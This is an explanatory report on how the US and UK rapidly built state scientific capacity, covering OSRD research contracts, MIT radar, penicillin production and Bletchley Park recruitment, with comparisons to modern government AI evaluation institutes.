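# Historical precedents for rapidly creating state scientific and technical capacity

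## What it means for a state to build technical capacity quickly

State technical capacity is a government's own ability to do, buy or judge scientific and technical work. Most governments build it over decades, through permanent laboratories, regulators and purchasing offices that train their staff. Several times since 1939, the United States and the United Kingdom have instead built it within months or a few years, to break codes, develop radar, run nuclear laboratories, fly in space, repair public websites and buy vaccines. Since 2023, new government artificial intelligence (AI) institutes have attempted something similar for testing advanced AI.

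Technical capacity is a narrower idea than the older one of state capacity. *Beyond State Capacity* (Williams 2020) describes state capacity as the bureaucracy's ability to implement a government's policy choices. Scholars developed the idea to explain why some countries grew strong administrations over the long run and others did not, and Williams argues that it works less well for a particular office or policy. Capacity refers to potential, and an office's performance can fall well below it because the work depends on many employees with different incentives and on several political masters who may want different things. In Williams's view, researchers can measure past performance, but claims about future capacity remain speculative.

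The World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity* likewise focuses on single institutions rather than whole governments, because quality varies so much within a country. In Brazil, for example, the share of recruitment through interviews ranges from zero to 30 percent depending on the institution. A government may have an excellent finance ministry but nobody who can read a radar specification.

### Doing, buying and judging

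A state can do technical work with its own scientists and engineers. It can also buy the work from firms and universities as an informed buyer, which means knowing enough to specify the work and judge its quality. Or it can evaluate what others have made, as a drug regulator does when a company wants to sell a new medicine. All three require people with scientific training, but a body that is good at research may be poor at buying, and one that is good at evaluation may do no research.

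The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US research agency from which NASA grew, was strong in research. According to *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, about 55 percent of its activity already applied to space flight before the changeover to NASA, and almost all of its technical staff looked forward to a national space programme. Yet some laboratory staff doubted that the agency should develop hardware and manage programmes. Their doubts had a basis, because knowing how a capsule heats up on re-entry does not teach a researcher how to choose a manufacturer, write the contract and keep the work on schedule.

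American writers on procurement call the informed buyer a "smart buyer". *Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart* (Wong, Horn and colleagues, 2000) uses the term for in-house technical staff who can stand up to industry's engineers on the design, development and purchase of military systems. Wong and colleagues asked 55 people in US Army research organisations what makes a good smart buyer. General engineering experience ranked highest and industrial experience lowest, with education and recent hands-on research in between, though no factor stood out clearly. Army managers had picked the respondents, and the survey recorded their opinions, not the results of their purchases. Still, the ranking of hands-on research is relevant to any government that plans to contract everything out. The Army Materiel Command already outsourced about two-thirds of its science and technology budget,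 and Wong and colleagues warned that staff who only monitor contractors steadily lose the ability to do the work themselves, and with it their skill as buyers.

The worry predates 2000. In April 1962 the US budget director, David Bell, sent President Kennedy the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962). Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) recounts that Bell recommended the government keep relying heavily on private contractors, but with enough technical competence to make its own decisions rather than simply adopt their advice. He also found that this competence was eroding, partly because contractors were competing with the government for the same scarce people.

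According to the National Research Council's *Outsourcing Management Functions for the Acquisition of Federal Facilities* (2000), such a buyer must itself define the project, set the measures of progress, assess progress against them, and provide steady leadership. It may hire others to collect the data for those measures.

The council's list, written for agencies that commission buildings, also fits the failure of HealthCare.gov, the US federal website for health insurance, which gave many users trouble when enrolment opened on 1 October 2013. The responsible agency had money and contractors but lacked the ability to specify what it wanted and check what it was getting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Healthcare.gov* (2014), found that the agency had ordered the work before it knew how many states the site would serve or how many people might enrol. Staff were unsure who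 could approve a contractor's request to spend more. The agency delayed a review of the site's readiness from March to September 2013, weeks before the launch, and then launched without verifying that the site met its performance requirements. Between September 2011 and February 2014, the sum committed to the main system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million.

A very small office, by contrast, can be strong at judging. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had a doctorate in pharmacology and a medical degree, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a reviewer of new drugs. About a month later she received an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already available in dozens of countries. In an interview for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave it to the newest reviewer because they expected an easy case. The group had twelve or thirteen medical officers, all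 poorly paid and some half-time, and a drug was approved automatically if the agency didn't object within sixty days. Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of safety was inadequate, and she kept refusing under constant pressure from the company, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which were eventually found to have affected thousands of babies.

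The reviewers needed the training to read the evidence and the legal power to refuse a drug, but not the ability to develop one. It is harder to tell how much of the credit belongs to the office and how much to Kelsey, because under the sixty-day rule a drug could reach the market if someone forgot a single file, and Kelsey understood that this had happened once.

### Crash programmes

A crash programme is a state effort that puts speed ahead of cost and normal procedure because its leaders think delay would be very harmful. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021), the economists Gross and Sampat explain why research under such conditions differs from ordinary research, and define a crisis as "an immediate, extreme threat to human life, prosperity, or freedom". Their longer survey, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), adds that crisis problems are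 often unanticipated.

The usual economic case for public research funding goes back to Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. A firm that pays for research takes an uncertain risk and cannot keep all of the benefit, so markets supply too little research and the government should fund the rest. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat 2022) accepts this argument for a crisis but considers it incomplete. A government in a crisis wants a specific problem solved, and it must mostly work with the basic science already available. Spending too much on research wastes money, but spending too little may lead to deaths or a lost war. Gross and Sampat describe crisis policy as aiming to limit losses rather than to promote gains, as ordinary research policy does.

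When speed matters, practices that would look wasteful in normal times make sense. During the Second World War, the US government paid for several methods of separating uranium isotopes at once because nobody knew which would work on a large scale. If each of *n* approaches independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.3, a single approach has a 30 percent chance of success, while four together have a 76 percent chance. The three extra attempts are worth funding if the 0.46 increase in probability, multiplied by the loss that a success would avert, is more than they cost. The gain is smaller when all four depend on the same doubtful science, because they will then tend to fail together.

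Coordination with users also matters more. Soldiers and hospital staff know about field conditions that laboratory researchers may not, such as that a radar set must work in freezing weather or that a clinic has no deep freezer for its vaccines. Gross and Sampat also describe coordination among the researchers. In the wartime search for malaria drugs, which covered thousands of compounds, a central office distributed the candidates to avoid gaps and needless duplication.

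A government in a hurry cannot wait for research to finish before starting production. It may resort to at-risk funding, which means paying for development or production before anyone knows whether the product works. Gross and Sampat say existing economic models do not address how much factory capacity to build this way, or for how many candidate products.

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, reduce the choices in any crash programme to six: what to support, whom to support, how to pay them, how to get them to take part, who coordinates the work, and how results get into use. This is a good checklist, but it comes largely from one organisation on the winning side of one war. Gross and Sampat ask whether there are failed crisis programmes to learn from, and the later journal version, *The World War II crisis innovation model*, cautions that there are limits to generalising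 from the war to other settings.

### How to measure speed

This report uses four dates to measure how quickly each body became competent: its founding, the arrival of its first specialist staff, its first working output, and the first output that users or outside experts relied on. Time to competence is the number of months from the founding to the first relied-on output. The two dates in between help show where delays occurred. If specialists arrived late, hiring was slow, and if a working product went unused, the problem lay with the users or their trust in the new body.

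This yardstick follows Williams in measuring what a body did rather than what it might have been able to do. The first difficulty in applying it is choosing a founding date. President Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee on 27 June 1940 and made it part of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) on 28 June 1941. Counting from the second date would leave out a year in which, according to Gross and Sampat, the committee started more than 200 research contracts. The earlier date is fairer where the leaders and the task carried over. The same question arises for the British AI institute, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) dates to November 2023, although a government taskforce had begun the work earlier that year.

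Reliance is also weaker evidence than success. Users may rely on a poor product because they have no alternative, as the first customers of HealthCare.gov did. When a body's job is to make judgements, few outsiders may be able to check them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) raises this problem for AI: the skill needed to evaluate general-purpose systems is so scarce that it makes sense to concentrate it in one institution, which may then be the only body able to assess its own evaluations. Reliance therefore counts for more when outside experts could have rejected the output.

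How quickly a new body builds capacity also depends on its starting stock, meaning the people, knowledge, laboratories and designs it inherited or received. According to *Organizing for Exploration*, a little over 80 percent of NASA's engineers and scientists in the 1960s and 1970s had worked in NACA or in the Army and Navy organisations that NASA absorbed. A short time to competence at NASA is therefore weaker evidence of quick hiring than it would be at a body that started with no staff. Similarly, the makers of COVID-19 vaccines could move fast because scientists already had a basic understanding of mRNA, the molecule on which several of the vaccines depend.

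### The historical bodies

Bletchley Park, OSRD and the UK Vaccine Taskforce were crash programmes, and NASA, under pressure from Soviet space launches, was nearly one. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the laboratories of a crash programme. Governments created the digital services in response to expensive failures in ordinary government computing.

| Body | Country | Founding date | Purpose | Main kind of capacity |
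|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, wartime home of the Government Code and Cypher School | UK | August 1939 (the school itself dates from 1919) | Read enemy coded messages | Doing |
| Office of Scientific Research and Development | US | June 1940 as the National Defense Research Committee; June 1941 under its final name | Apply civilian science to weapons and military medicine | Buying |
| Atomic Energy Commission | US | August 1946 by law; took control in January 1947 | Run nuclear research and production under civilian control | Buying, through laboratories that contractors operated |
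| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | US | October 1958 | Carry out civil research and missions in aeronautics and space | Doing and buying |
| Government Digital Service | UK | 2011 | Build and improve online public services | Doing and judging |
| US Digital Service | US | August 2014 | Repair and improve federal digital services | Doing and buying |
| Vaccine Taskforce | UK | April 2020 | Secure COVID-19 vaccines for the population | Buying |

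An AI institute is a government body, founded in 2023 or later, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its main job is to evaluate models, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical bodies centred on that work. They mostly lack the power that Kelsey had. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions with an institute or an equivalent, and none of these bodies can enforce anything. The institutes' founders had to acquire scarce expertise quickly, much of it from private companies, so in April 2023 the British government announced the forerunner of its institute as a taskforce modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce.

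## Contracting research to universities and firms: the Office of Scientific Research and Development

At the start of 1940 the US government had no regular way to put the country's best scientists to work on weapons. It paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. According to Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), the official history of OSRD, few outstanding scientists took jobs in those laboratories in peacetime, because universities and industry offered better pay and more freedom. The National Academy of Sciences could advise the government through its National Research Council, but the council lacked funds and its committees were often slow.

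### The founding

Vannevar Bush was an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. He also chaired NACA, the aeronautics agency, which had a better arrangement. Military officers and civilians sat on one committee, and the agency already gave universities a few research contracts. In May 1940 Bush had NACA's secretary draft a law for a similar committee that would cover every weapon except aircraft.

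As German armies advanced across France, Bush went to the president instead of Congress. On 12 June he showed Roosevelt a proposal of six bullet points, which Roosevelt approved in ten minutes, according to Carnegie Science. The Council of National Defense, an inactive group of cabinet secretaries dating from 1916, created the National Defense Research Committee by order on 27 June. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, describes this as a quick way to give the committee the legal power to sign contracts and easy access to presidential funds. Some complained that a small group of scientists and engineers had made an "end run" around the normal channels, and Bush later agreed that they had.

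The committee had eight members. Bush chaired it, and the other civilians were James Conant, president of Harvard; Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Frank Jewett, head of both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Telephone Laboratories; Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech); and Conway Coe, the commissioner of patents. The Army and Navy each sent an officer. When Bush telephoned to invite him, Conant asked only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would head it.

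Work began before the committee was legally founded. By 20 June the general who was to represent the Army had supplied three lists of research projects. Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities about their staff and facilities, and Conant sent a more detailed request to the fifty best equipped. By early August the committee had a directory of who could do what, which its users called "the Bible".

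At their first meeting, on 2 July, the members decided to contract research out rather than do it themselves. *The World War II crisis innovation model* calls this radical for its time, because scientists' wish for autonomy and taxpayers' need for accountability had stalled earlier attempts at large-scale government funding. The committee expected scientists to be scarcer than money. It turned mainly to universities because industry would soon be busy making weapons and most academics preferred to stay in their own laboratories. On 29 August, nine weeks after its founding, the committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, which started work without waiting for the paperwork.

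In its first year, the committee could pay for research but not for the engineering that turns a laboratory device into a usable product. It did no medical research and had no good way to coordinate with NACA and the military's own researchers. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941) therefore created OSRD, with a director who answered to the president and could sign contracts with individuals, universities and firms. The old committee continued inside the Office, alongside a new Committee on Medical Research, and the members of both served without pay. The Office also took over the research on uranium, which had moved slowly since 1939.

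### How a project moved through the Office

On 3 October 1940, chemists at a committee meeting in Washington heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in airmen's breathing equipment. After thinking about it for several days, Linus Pauling, a chemist from Caltech, concluded that oxygen's response to a magnet was the physical property that most clearly separated it from other common gases. He designed a meter based on that property, and Caltech developed it under a contract with the committee.

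The Office's divisions contained small sections of scientists who specialised in one kind of problem. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began when these scientists met officers who knew the problem in the field. Ideas could also come from the military services or an Allied government. The section wrote a proposal with a plan of action, possible contractors, and the likely cost and duration. The full committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve an urgent request immediately.

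The Office then sent the contractor a letter of intent, which let work start before the two sides signed a full contract. Irvin Stewart, the Office's chief administrator, recalled that contractors almost always began this way, weeks or months before the contract was ready. The contract was short, often six months, with an informal understanding that the Office would extend it if the work went well. This gave the Office regular chances to end projects that were going badly.

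During the research, a liaison officer from the Army or Navy passed information between the laboratory and the service, helped with field tests and prepared for manufacture. These officers changed jobs often, which *The World War II crisis innovation model* describes as a problem the Office never fully solved.

When a device was ready for testing, the Office's Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer to make enough copies for the test, which might need a single radar set or thousands of rockets. The first field tests showed that a good device could fail because military testers lacked expertise. They often invented their own tests, misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions, so the Office began sending scientists into the field with the equipment. The scientists also had to stop commanders from giving up on a device after its first faults or using it for jobs it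 could not do. If the tests succeeded, the Army or Navy ordered the device in quantity.

In medicine, by contrast, laboratories sent their own proposals to the Committee on Medical Research. It passed them to more than thirty expert committees of the National Research Council, which gave each proposal a letter grade, and it usually funded the ones they recommended. This kind of peer review is now routine in medical research, but nobody had used it on this scale before.

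### The research contract

In a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, quoted by Owens, Bush explained why contracts for research differed from contracts for goods. Neither side knew what the researchers would find, how they would find it or what it would cost. A research contract therefore could not contain specifications, go out to competitive bidding or require a performance bond, a guarantee that pays the buyer if the contractor fails to deliver. The contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report its findings by a certain date. The contract stated the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers, and the government paid them whether or not they solved the problem.

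OSRD lacked the detailed specification that an informed buyer can normally use to check finished work, so it depended on the scientists in its sections to choose good contractors and to notice when a project was failing. It got this expertise by borrowing many of its leaders from the universities and firms that did the work.

Bush's favourite example of what this freedom allowed was the proximity fuze, a small radio device that explodes a shell when it comes near its target. In his foreword to Baxter's history, he recalled that the idea had looked absurd, because a fuze containing glass vacuum tubes had to fit inside a shell and survive being fired from a gun. He thought it would never have come through conventional military channels. OSRD authorised $26.4 million for the project, and American forces used the shells against aircraft, flying bombs and infantry. Bush had an obvious interest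 in this conclusion, but the fuze shows that the Office would back an unlikely idea that the military had not designed.

The contracts also paid overhead, a share of a contractor's general costs, such as buildings and administration. This was new in government research, and it meant that universities did not have to subsidise their war work. Working out a fair rate was difficult, and MIT kept a rate of 50 percent on its smaller contracts while it negotiated ceilings on the total. All of this developed under fairly ordinary legal powers. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9219* (1942) extended the wartime emergency contracting rules to the Office only in August 1942, two years after the first contracts.

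#### Who would own the inventions

Patents caused more trouble because the committee's first contracts gave it sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own the patent. The principle was that the public should own what it paid for, but several firms refused to sign.

*The World War II crisis innovation model* quotes Stewart's account of the companies' objection. The committee was asking companies to take their best people off their own projects and to work at cost. Much of the research was close to what the companies already did, and some of it only adapted inventions they had paid for themselves. Under the first clause, a company might lose the right to use an invention made by its own staff, while the government licensed it to a competitor.

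After long negotiations the committee offered a new clause, known as the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention. The government received a permanent, royalty-free licence for military and national defence purposes, though it failed to obtain one for all government uses. Contractors had to report every invention, and if they chose not to patent one, the government could patent it and give them a free licence in return.

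The original clause became the "short form". The Office kept it for medical research and for large university laboratories where the government paid for most of the equipment and staff. Contracts for uranium research began under the long form, but the contractors agreed to switch to the short form once an atomic bomb looked possible.

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on patents | The government | The contractor had first choice |
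| What the other side received | Whatever rights the government allowed | A free government licence for defence uses |
| Typical use | Medical research, large university laboratories | Industrial firms |

The compromise brought in the firms but did not end the arguments. Owens found patent disputes with Raytheon and General Motors in the Office's files. In the search for malaria drugs, many companies never signed formal contracts, possibly because the medical committee used the short form. Instead, they supplied information about their compounds in confidence.

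### Radar at MIT

Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes from aircraft or ships. Shorter waves allow a narrower beam, which locates a target more precisely, and an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft. In the summer of 1940, a section of the committee studied microwaves, which are very short radio waves, and found no transmitter that could produce them with enough power for radar.

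In September 1940 a British scientific mission led by Sir Henry Tizard brought a cavity magnetron to Washington. Physicists at the University of Birmingham had invented this palm-sized device only eight months earlier. Stever (2002), a physicist who joined the American radar programme, reports in his memoir *In War and Peace* that the magnetron produced ten kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimetres, about a thousand times the output of the best American tube.

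The microwave section approved a central laboratory on 18 October, with a starting budget of $455,000. It chose MIT, which had some microwave specialists and was close to an airport and the sea. Compton had to be persuaded because he worried about the effect on the campus, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later research centre that drew many of its first staff from the project. The organisers recruited the core staff at a physics conference at MIT that autumn. They called the new centre the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think it studied nuclear physics, which then seemed to have no use in the war.

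About 20 scientists started work on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and the government completed a contract. By early January 1941 they were testing a radar set on the roof, with separate antennas for sending and receiving. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates the first rooftop set to December.) Aircraft had little room for two antennas, and Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) recounts that in February the team worked out how to switch a single antenna between sending and receiving. In March they flew a set over Cape Cod and detected another aircraft, as well as ships and submarines.

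In February 1941, before that flight, the Army asked the laboratory to make experimental sets for its planes. The committee was then seven to eight months old. The request was an early sign that a user trusted its work, although a few experimental sets were still far from radar in regular use.

Much of this speed came from existing knowledge and technology. The basic science of radar was well known before the war, and American military laboratories had already experimented with longer waves. The magnetron, which the British had given to the United States, removed the main technical obstacle. The laboratory still had to develop a receiver and other parts and make them work together, but without the magnetron its staff could not have built a useful set by January.

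In July 1941 Congress was late in passing the annual budget, so MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee half a million dollars for the salaries of the laboratory's key staff. When that seemed too little, Compton persuaded John D. Rockefeller Jr. to guarantee another half million. Congress soon provided the funds.

Manufacturing was harder than the organisers expected. They had planned to give a company a working model to produce in quantity, but few companies had experience with radar, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Instead, a company would send engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device and prepare drawings. The company and the laboratory then tested prototypes before setting up production. In the last years of the war, the same engineers often followed a project from start to finish.

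The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* (1996) credits it with designing almost half of the radar used in the war. Radar was important against German submarines. MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 combined, when aircraft with radar destroyed 25 submarines. Radar wasn't the only reason, as Bush's list of what defeated the submarines includes sonar, rockets, homing torpedoes and better depth charges.

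### Two ways to make penicillin

In 1929 Alexander Fleming reported that a mould produced penicillin, a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. An Oxford team under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it a decade later but could not make enough for human trials. Florey went to the United States for help in 1941 and met A. N. Richards, chairman of the Committee on Medical Research, who promised to do everything possible to speed up production.

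Richards's committee backed both growing more penicillin from mould, which was a production problem, and working out its chemical structure to make it artificially, which was a research problem. For the artificial version, the committee chose nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Several of the firms were already working on it, so their contracts involved no money and served mainly to share information and settle patent rights.

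Scientists promised artificial penicillin within months, but they could not find a practical way to make it during the war. The chemistry was harder than they had thought, they had too little penicillin to experiment on, and the British and American teams did not share enough information. The committee ended the programme once natural penicillin was plentiful. The research still helped chemists develop partly artificial penicillins in the 1950s.

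Output of natural penicillin rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so the number of people who could be treated each month rose from about 40 to nearly 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

OSRD deserves only part of the credit. Its medical committee persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part, helped them avoid antitrust problems and organised clinical tests, which produced reports on more than 10,000 patients. But the Department of Agriculture's laboratory worked on raising the yield from the mould, the companies paid for much of the development themselves, and the War Production Board led the expansion of the factories. The episode is therefore better evidence for the value of coordination between agencies than for the value of research contracts.

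Penicillin also illustrates a possible drawback of funding several approaches at once. Work on a synthetic version may have slowed efforts to produce natural penicillin, because companies allegedly hesitated to build plants that the synthetic version might soon make worthless.

### Spending and its concentration

OSRD's budget grew from $6.2 million in the year ending in mid-1941 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after that. By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million, equivalent to over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, on more than 2,500 contracts. About 1,500 of these came from the National Defense Research Committee and 570 from the medical committee, and roughly 100 more were for research on atomic fission.

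The Office itself was small. *The World War II crisis innovation model* gives a peak of 850 full-time paid employees and 1,500 personnel in all, while Owens gives about 1,000 paid staff and 400 unpaid. Most of the scientists worked for the contractors. By October 1941, the Office's research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists.

Most of the money went to a few institutions. MIT received $106.8 million, or 23 percent of all research spending, nearly all of it for the Radiation Laboratory. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent, and the ten largest firms 12.5 percent. The Office chose contractors that could start with the fewest new staff and buildings, which favoured institutions that were already strong, so places without a strong university in 1940 mostly missed out. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020)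 found that this spending helped to create local clusters of high-technology industry, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

There was also a conflict of interest. The three largest university contractors, MIT, Caltech and Harvard, together received 46 percent of the money, and each had one of its people on the founding committee. The largest industrial contractor, Western Electric, part-owned Jewett's Bell Laboratories. This does not prove favouritism, since these institutions had many of the country's best physicists and engineers, and Compton was reluctant to host the radar project. But a government will find it hard to show that it chose contractors fairly if the officials who award the contracts come from the leading contractors.

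### Rivalries and human costs

Bush had promised that his committee would add to the military's research, not replace it, but the Naval Research Laboratory still saw it as a competitor. Bush won support from other Navy offices and prevailed, but research groups across the government kept competing for scientists and materials. OSRD's own divisions also fought, and Bush had to settle at least one dispute by decree, when two divisions wanted to develop radar that could aim guns.

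Baxter's official history describes less conflict and says the original committee had no jurisdictional disputes. The difference matters because so much of the record comes from insiders. Baxter worked for the Office, Stewart ran its administration, and Bush and Conant both published their own accounts. *The World War II crisis innovation model* relies on all four but warns that they may have had policy aims. The figures for contracts and spending are more reliable, since they come from the Office's files in the National Archives. Claims about cooperation deserve more doubt. Owens cites later research which found that hostility between the Navy and civilian experts slowed the war against submarines.

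Some of the medical research would be illegal or unacceptable today. The Committee on Medical Research funded trials of malaria drugs and an influenza vaccine, and researchers sometimes ran its trials on prisoners and people in institutions. Baxter's book includes a photograph captioned "Malarial convicts contribute to knowledge of the disease." Part of the programme's speed may have come from ready access to people who could not easily refuse.

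The malaria programme also shows that a crash programme can spend heavily on work that turns out not to be needed in the crisis. It supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. Its best discovery, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. Troops instead took atabrine, a drug sold before the war, after the researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

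### Closing the Office

Bush did not want the Office to outlive the war. His 1945 report to the president, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, urged caution about using wartime methods in peacetime. He worried that a permanent agency of this kind would let officials direct scientists' work, and Owens quotes a 1947 letter in which Bush complained of the urge for "a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight". He also believed that temporary staff could take chances that permanent officials could not. The Office had mostly applied existing knowledge, and Bush wanted scientists to return to basic research and teaching so that the country would have new knowledge to apply.

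Vannevar Bush proposed a single National Research Foundation to pay for basic research. While Congress argued about it for five years, the Atomic Energy Commission took nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health took over the medical contracts, and the armed services funded weapons research. Some of these agencies kept the Office's rules on overhead and patents. When Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, it was only one funder among several.

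The Office took more than two years to close. By November 1947 it had fourteen staff left, and 260 contracts were still open because of patent questions. Truman's *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (1947) ended it on 31 December and gave its remaining business to the military.

Owens argues that the contract system caused some of what Bush disliked about the postwar years. It let the government mobilise quickly because the universities and firms already had the people and laboratories. But it also encouraged rapid growth in arrangements between public agencies and private contractors, which civilian officials struggled to oversee. Much of the Office's technical capacity belonged to its contractors, and when the Office closed, most of the researchers stayed in the universities and firms or went back to them.

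## Recruiting outside the civil service: Bletchley Park

Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, brought academics into government, whereas OSRD mostly left scientists in their universities and firms. The agency spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire. It had 53 employees when it began in 1919, and by December 1944 more than 10,000 people worked for it at Bletchley and other sites.

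Between the wars the agency had little money. Alastair Denniston, its head from 1919 to 1942, called it "the poor relation" of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which was short of cash itself. The agency entered the war with about 200 staff, so nearly all the people it needed had to come from outside.

### The professors

In the First World War the Admiralty needed codebreakers in a hurry. The founder of its codebreaking office, a former Cambridge professor, used his contacts at the university to find young men who were good at languages. Some of them returned to academic life after the war and looked for more recruits, since, as Denniston put it, they "knew the type required".

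Christopher Smith's *Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs* (2018) traces this system through the agency's letters. Denniston asked selected university officials to draw up short lists of suitable men. In 1932 he wrote to a contact at Oxford about possible recruits, and in 1935, as relations with Italy worsened, he warned the same man that he might need trustworthy people with a thorough knowledge of Italian. By 1938 the agency was giving short training courses at Oxford and Cambridge colleges, and academics who had taken them suggested colleagues and students. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician, picked several of his students, including Joan Clarke and John Herivel, both of whom became well-known codebreakers.

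Jot101's *Wartime codebreaking*, which summarises a 1986 article by the codebreaking historian Ralph Erskine, describes an emergency search in September 1939 for "men of the Professor type", a phrase of Denniston's. But the letters show that Denniston had been preparing for years, and he could recruit quickly because he already knew whom to ask. Nigel de Grey, the wartime deputy head, wrote in 1949 that direct contact with universities and schools had produced the original 60 "high-grade" people and many more afterwards.

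The interviews could be brief and vague. Harry Hinsley, a Cambridge history student, got his after a tutor put his name forward. According to Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley*, the interviewers remarked that he had travelled and done well in his exams, and asked whether he would prefer government service to conscription. He became an important naval analyst, and thought the work was more like interpreting a Latin text than serving at sea. He was later the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

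The agency had traditionally preferred linguists, historians and classicists. Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, finds that it was also recruiting mathematicians from at least 1929, as other countries began to encipher their messages by machine. Denniston thought a mathematician was probably the most suitable recruit, but added that several of his best people were classicists. Humanities scholars still served during the war, and the British Academy (2015) lists many who worked in military intelligence.

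Alan Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, credits the mathematicians with transforming the agency. Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, objects that a few mathematicians had worked there for years without transforming it. Turing and Welchman, who did change its methods, joined in 1939, when the agency also had a war to fight and new information from Poland.

### Chess players and the crossword

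Bletchley employed some of Britain's best chess players. Hugh Alexander and Harry Golombek had played for England at the Buenos Aires Olympiad, and in February 1945 the magazine *CHESS* reported that a Bletchley team had beaten Oxford University 8–4. Interviewers asked some recruits whether they played chess or did crosswords, according to the London Review of Books' *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*.

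The evidence for the most famous recruitment story is weaker. In January 1942 readers complained to the *Daily Telegraph* that its crossword was too easy. The chairman of a London club offered £100 to charity if anyone could solve one in twelve minutes, and the editor arranged a contest in the newsroom. Five people finished in time, but the fastest had misspelled a word, which left four winners.

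The Gale Review's *Cracking the Enigma Code* (2016) says that the War Office wrote to these four a few weeks later and that they became codebreakers. Futility Closet's *Audition* (2019) says only that "several" of the winners went to Bletchley. Michael Smith's popular history of Bletchley (1998) says that the newspaper ran the contest by request, to find recruits, and that every participant was approached afterwards. Not everyone who was approached was necessarily hired, so the detailed accounts support at most four recruits. By then the agency had well over a thousand staff and had been reading Enigma messages for about two years.

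### What the recruits had to work with

Enigma was the typewriter-like cipher machine that the German armed forces used for most of their secret radio messages. When the operator pressed a key, a current ran through three rotating wheels, or rotors, and lit up a different letter. At least one rotor moved with each key press, so the same key would usually light another letter the next time. Each rotor had 26 positions, which gave 26³, or 17,576, combinations for any one choice of rotors, and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters multiplied the possibilities enormously. The receiver needed to know the settings, which the Germans changed every day.

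By 1939 the British had largely given up on the German military versions of Enigma. Three mathematicians at the Polish Cipher Bureau, Marian Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki, had done much better. By 1938 the bureau had a machine, the *bomba*, that helped to find the settings, although German improvements to Enigma later defeated it. In July 1939, with a German invasion approaching, the Poles told the British and French everything they knew and gave them replicas of the Enigma machine.

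Bletchley's new recruits therefore started from a solution that had worked until recently. They began reading German army and air force messages early in 1940, around six months after the agency moved to Bletchley. By April the agency was sending intelligence to the War Office and the Air Ministry, mostly disguised as reports from spies. Only about 30 officers outside the agency and MI6 knew its true source. Commanders did not necessarily rely on these reports, and the disguise makes it harder to tell what they thought of the codebreakers' work.

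The naval version of Enigma took longer. Nobody was working on it when Turing arrived, and he later said he chose it because he could have it to himself. The codebreakers were reading German submarine messages by June 1941.

Turing also designed a British machine, the bombe, which Welchman soon improved. To use it, a codebreaker guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, often by looking at earlier messages of the same kind. The bombe ran through the rotor positions and stopped at those that fitted the guess, which staff then tested. Development began in October 1939, and the British Tabulating Machine Company delivered a prototype in April or May 1940 (Christopher Smith gives both months). A better model followed in August.

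The project's budget was £100,000, and many people in the agency doubted that the machine would work. An internal history of Turing's section describes "long and bitter battles" over its production. Two older colleagues, Edward Travis and Frank Birch, argued for it and won. Travis, Denniston's deputy, had been a naval officer and Birch was a historian; neither was a mathematician. Birch believed the Germans' naval cipher could be broken "because it had to be broken", as Alexander put it. Without their support, Turing's machine might not have been built.

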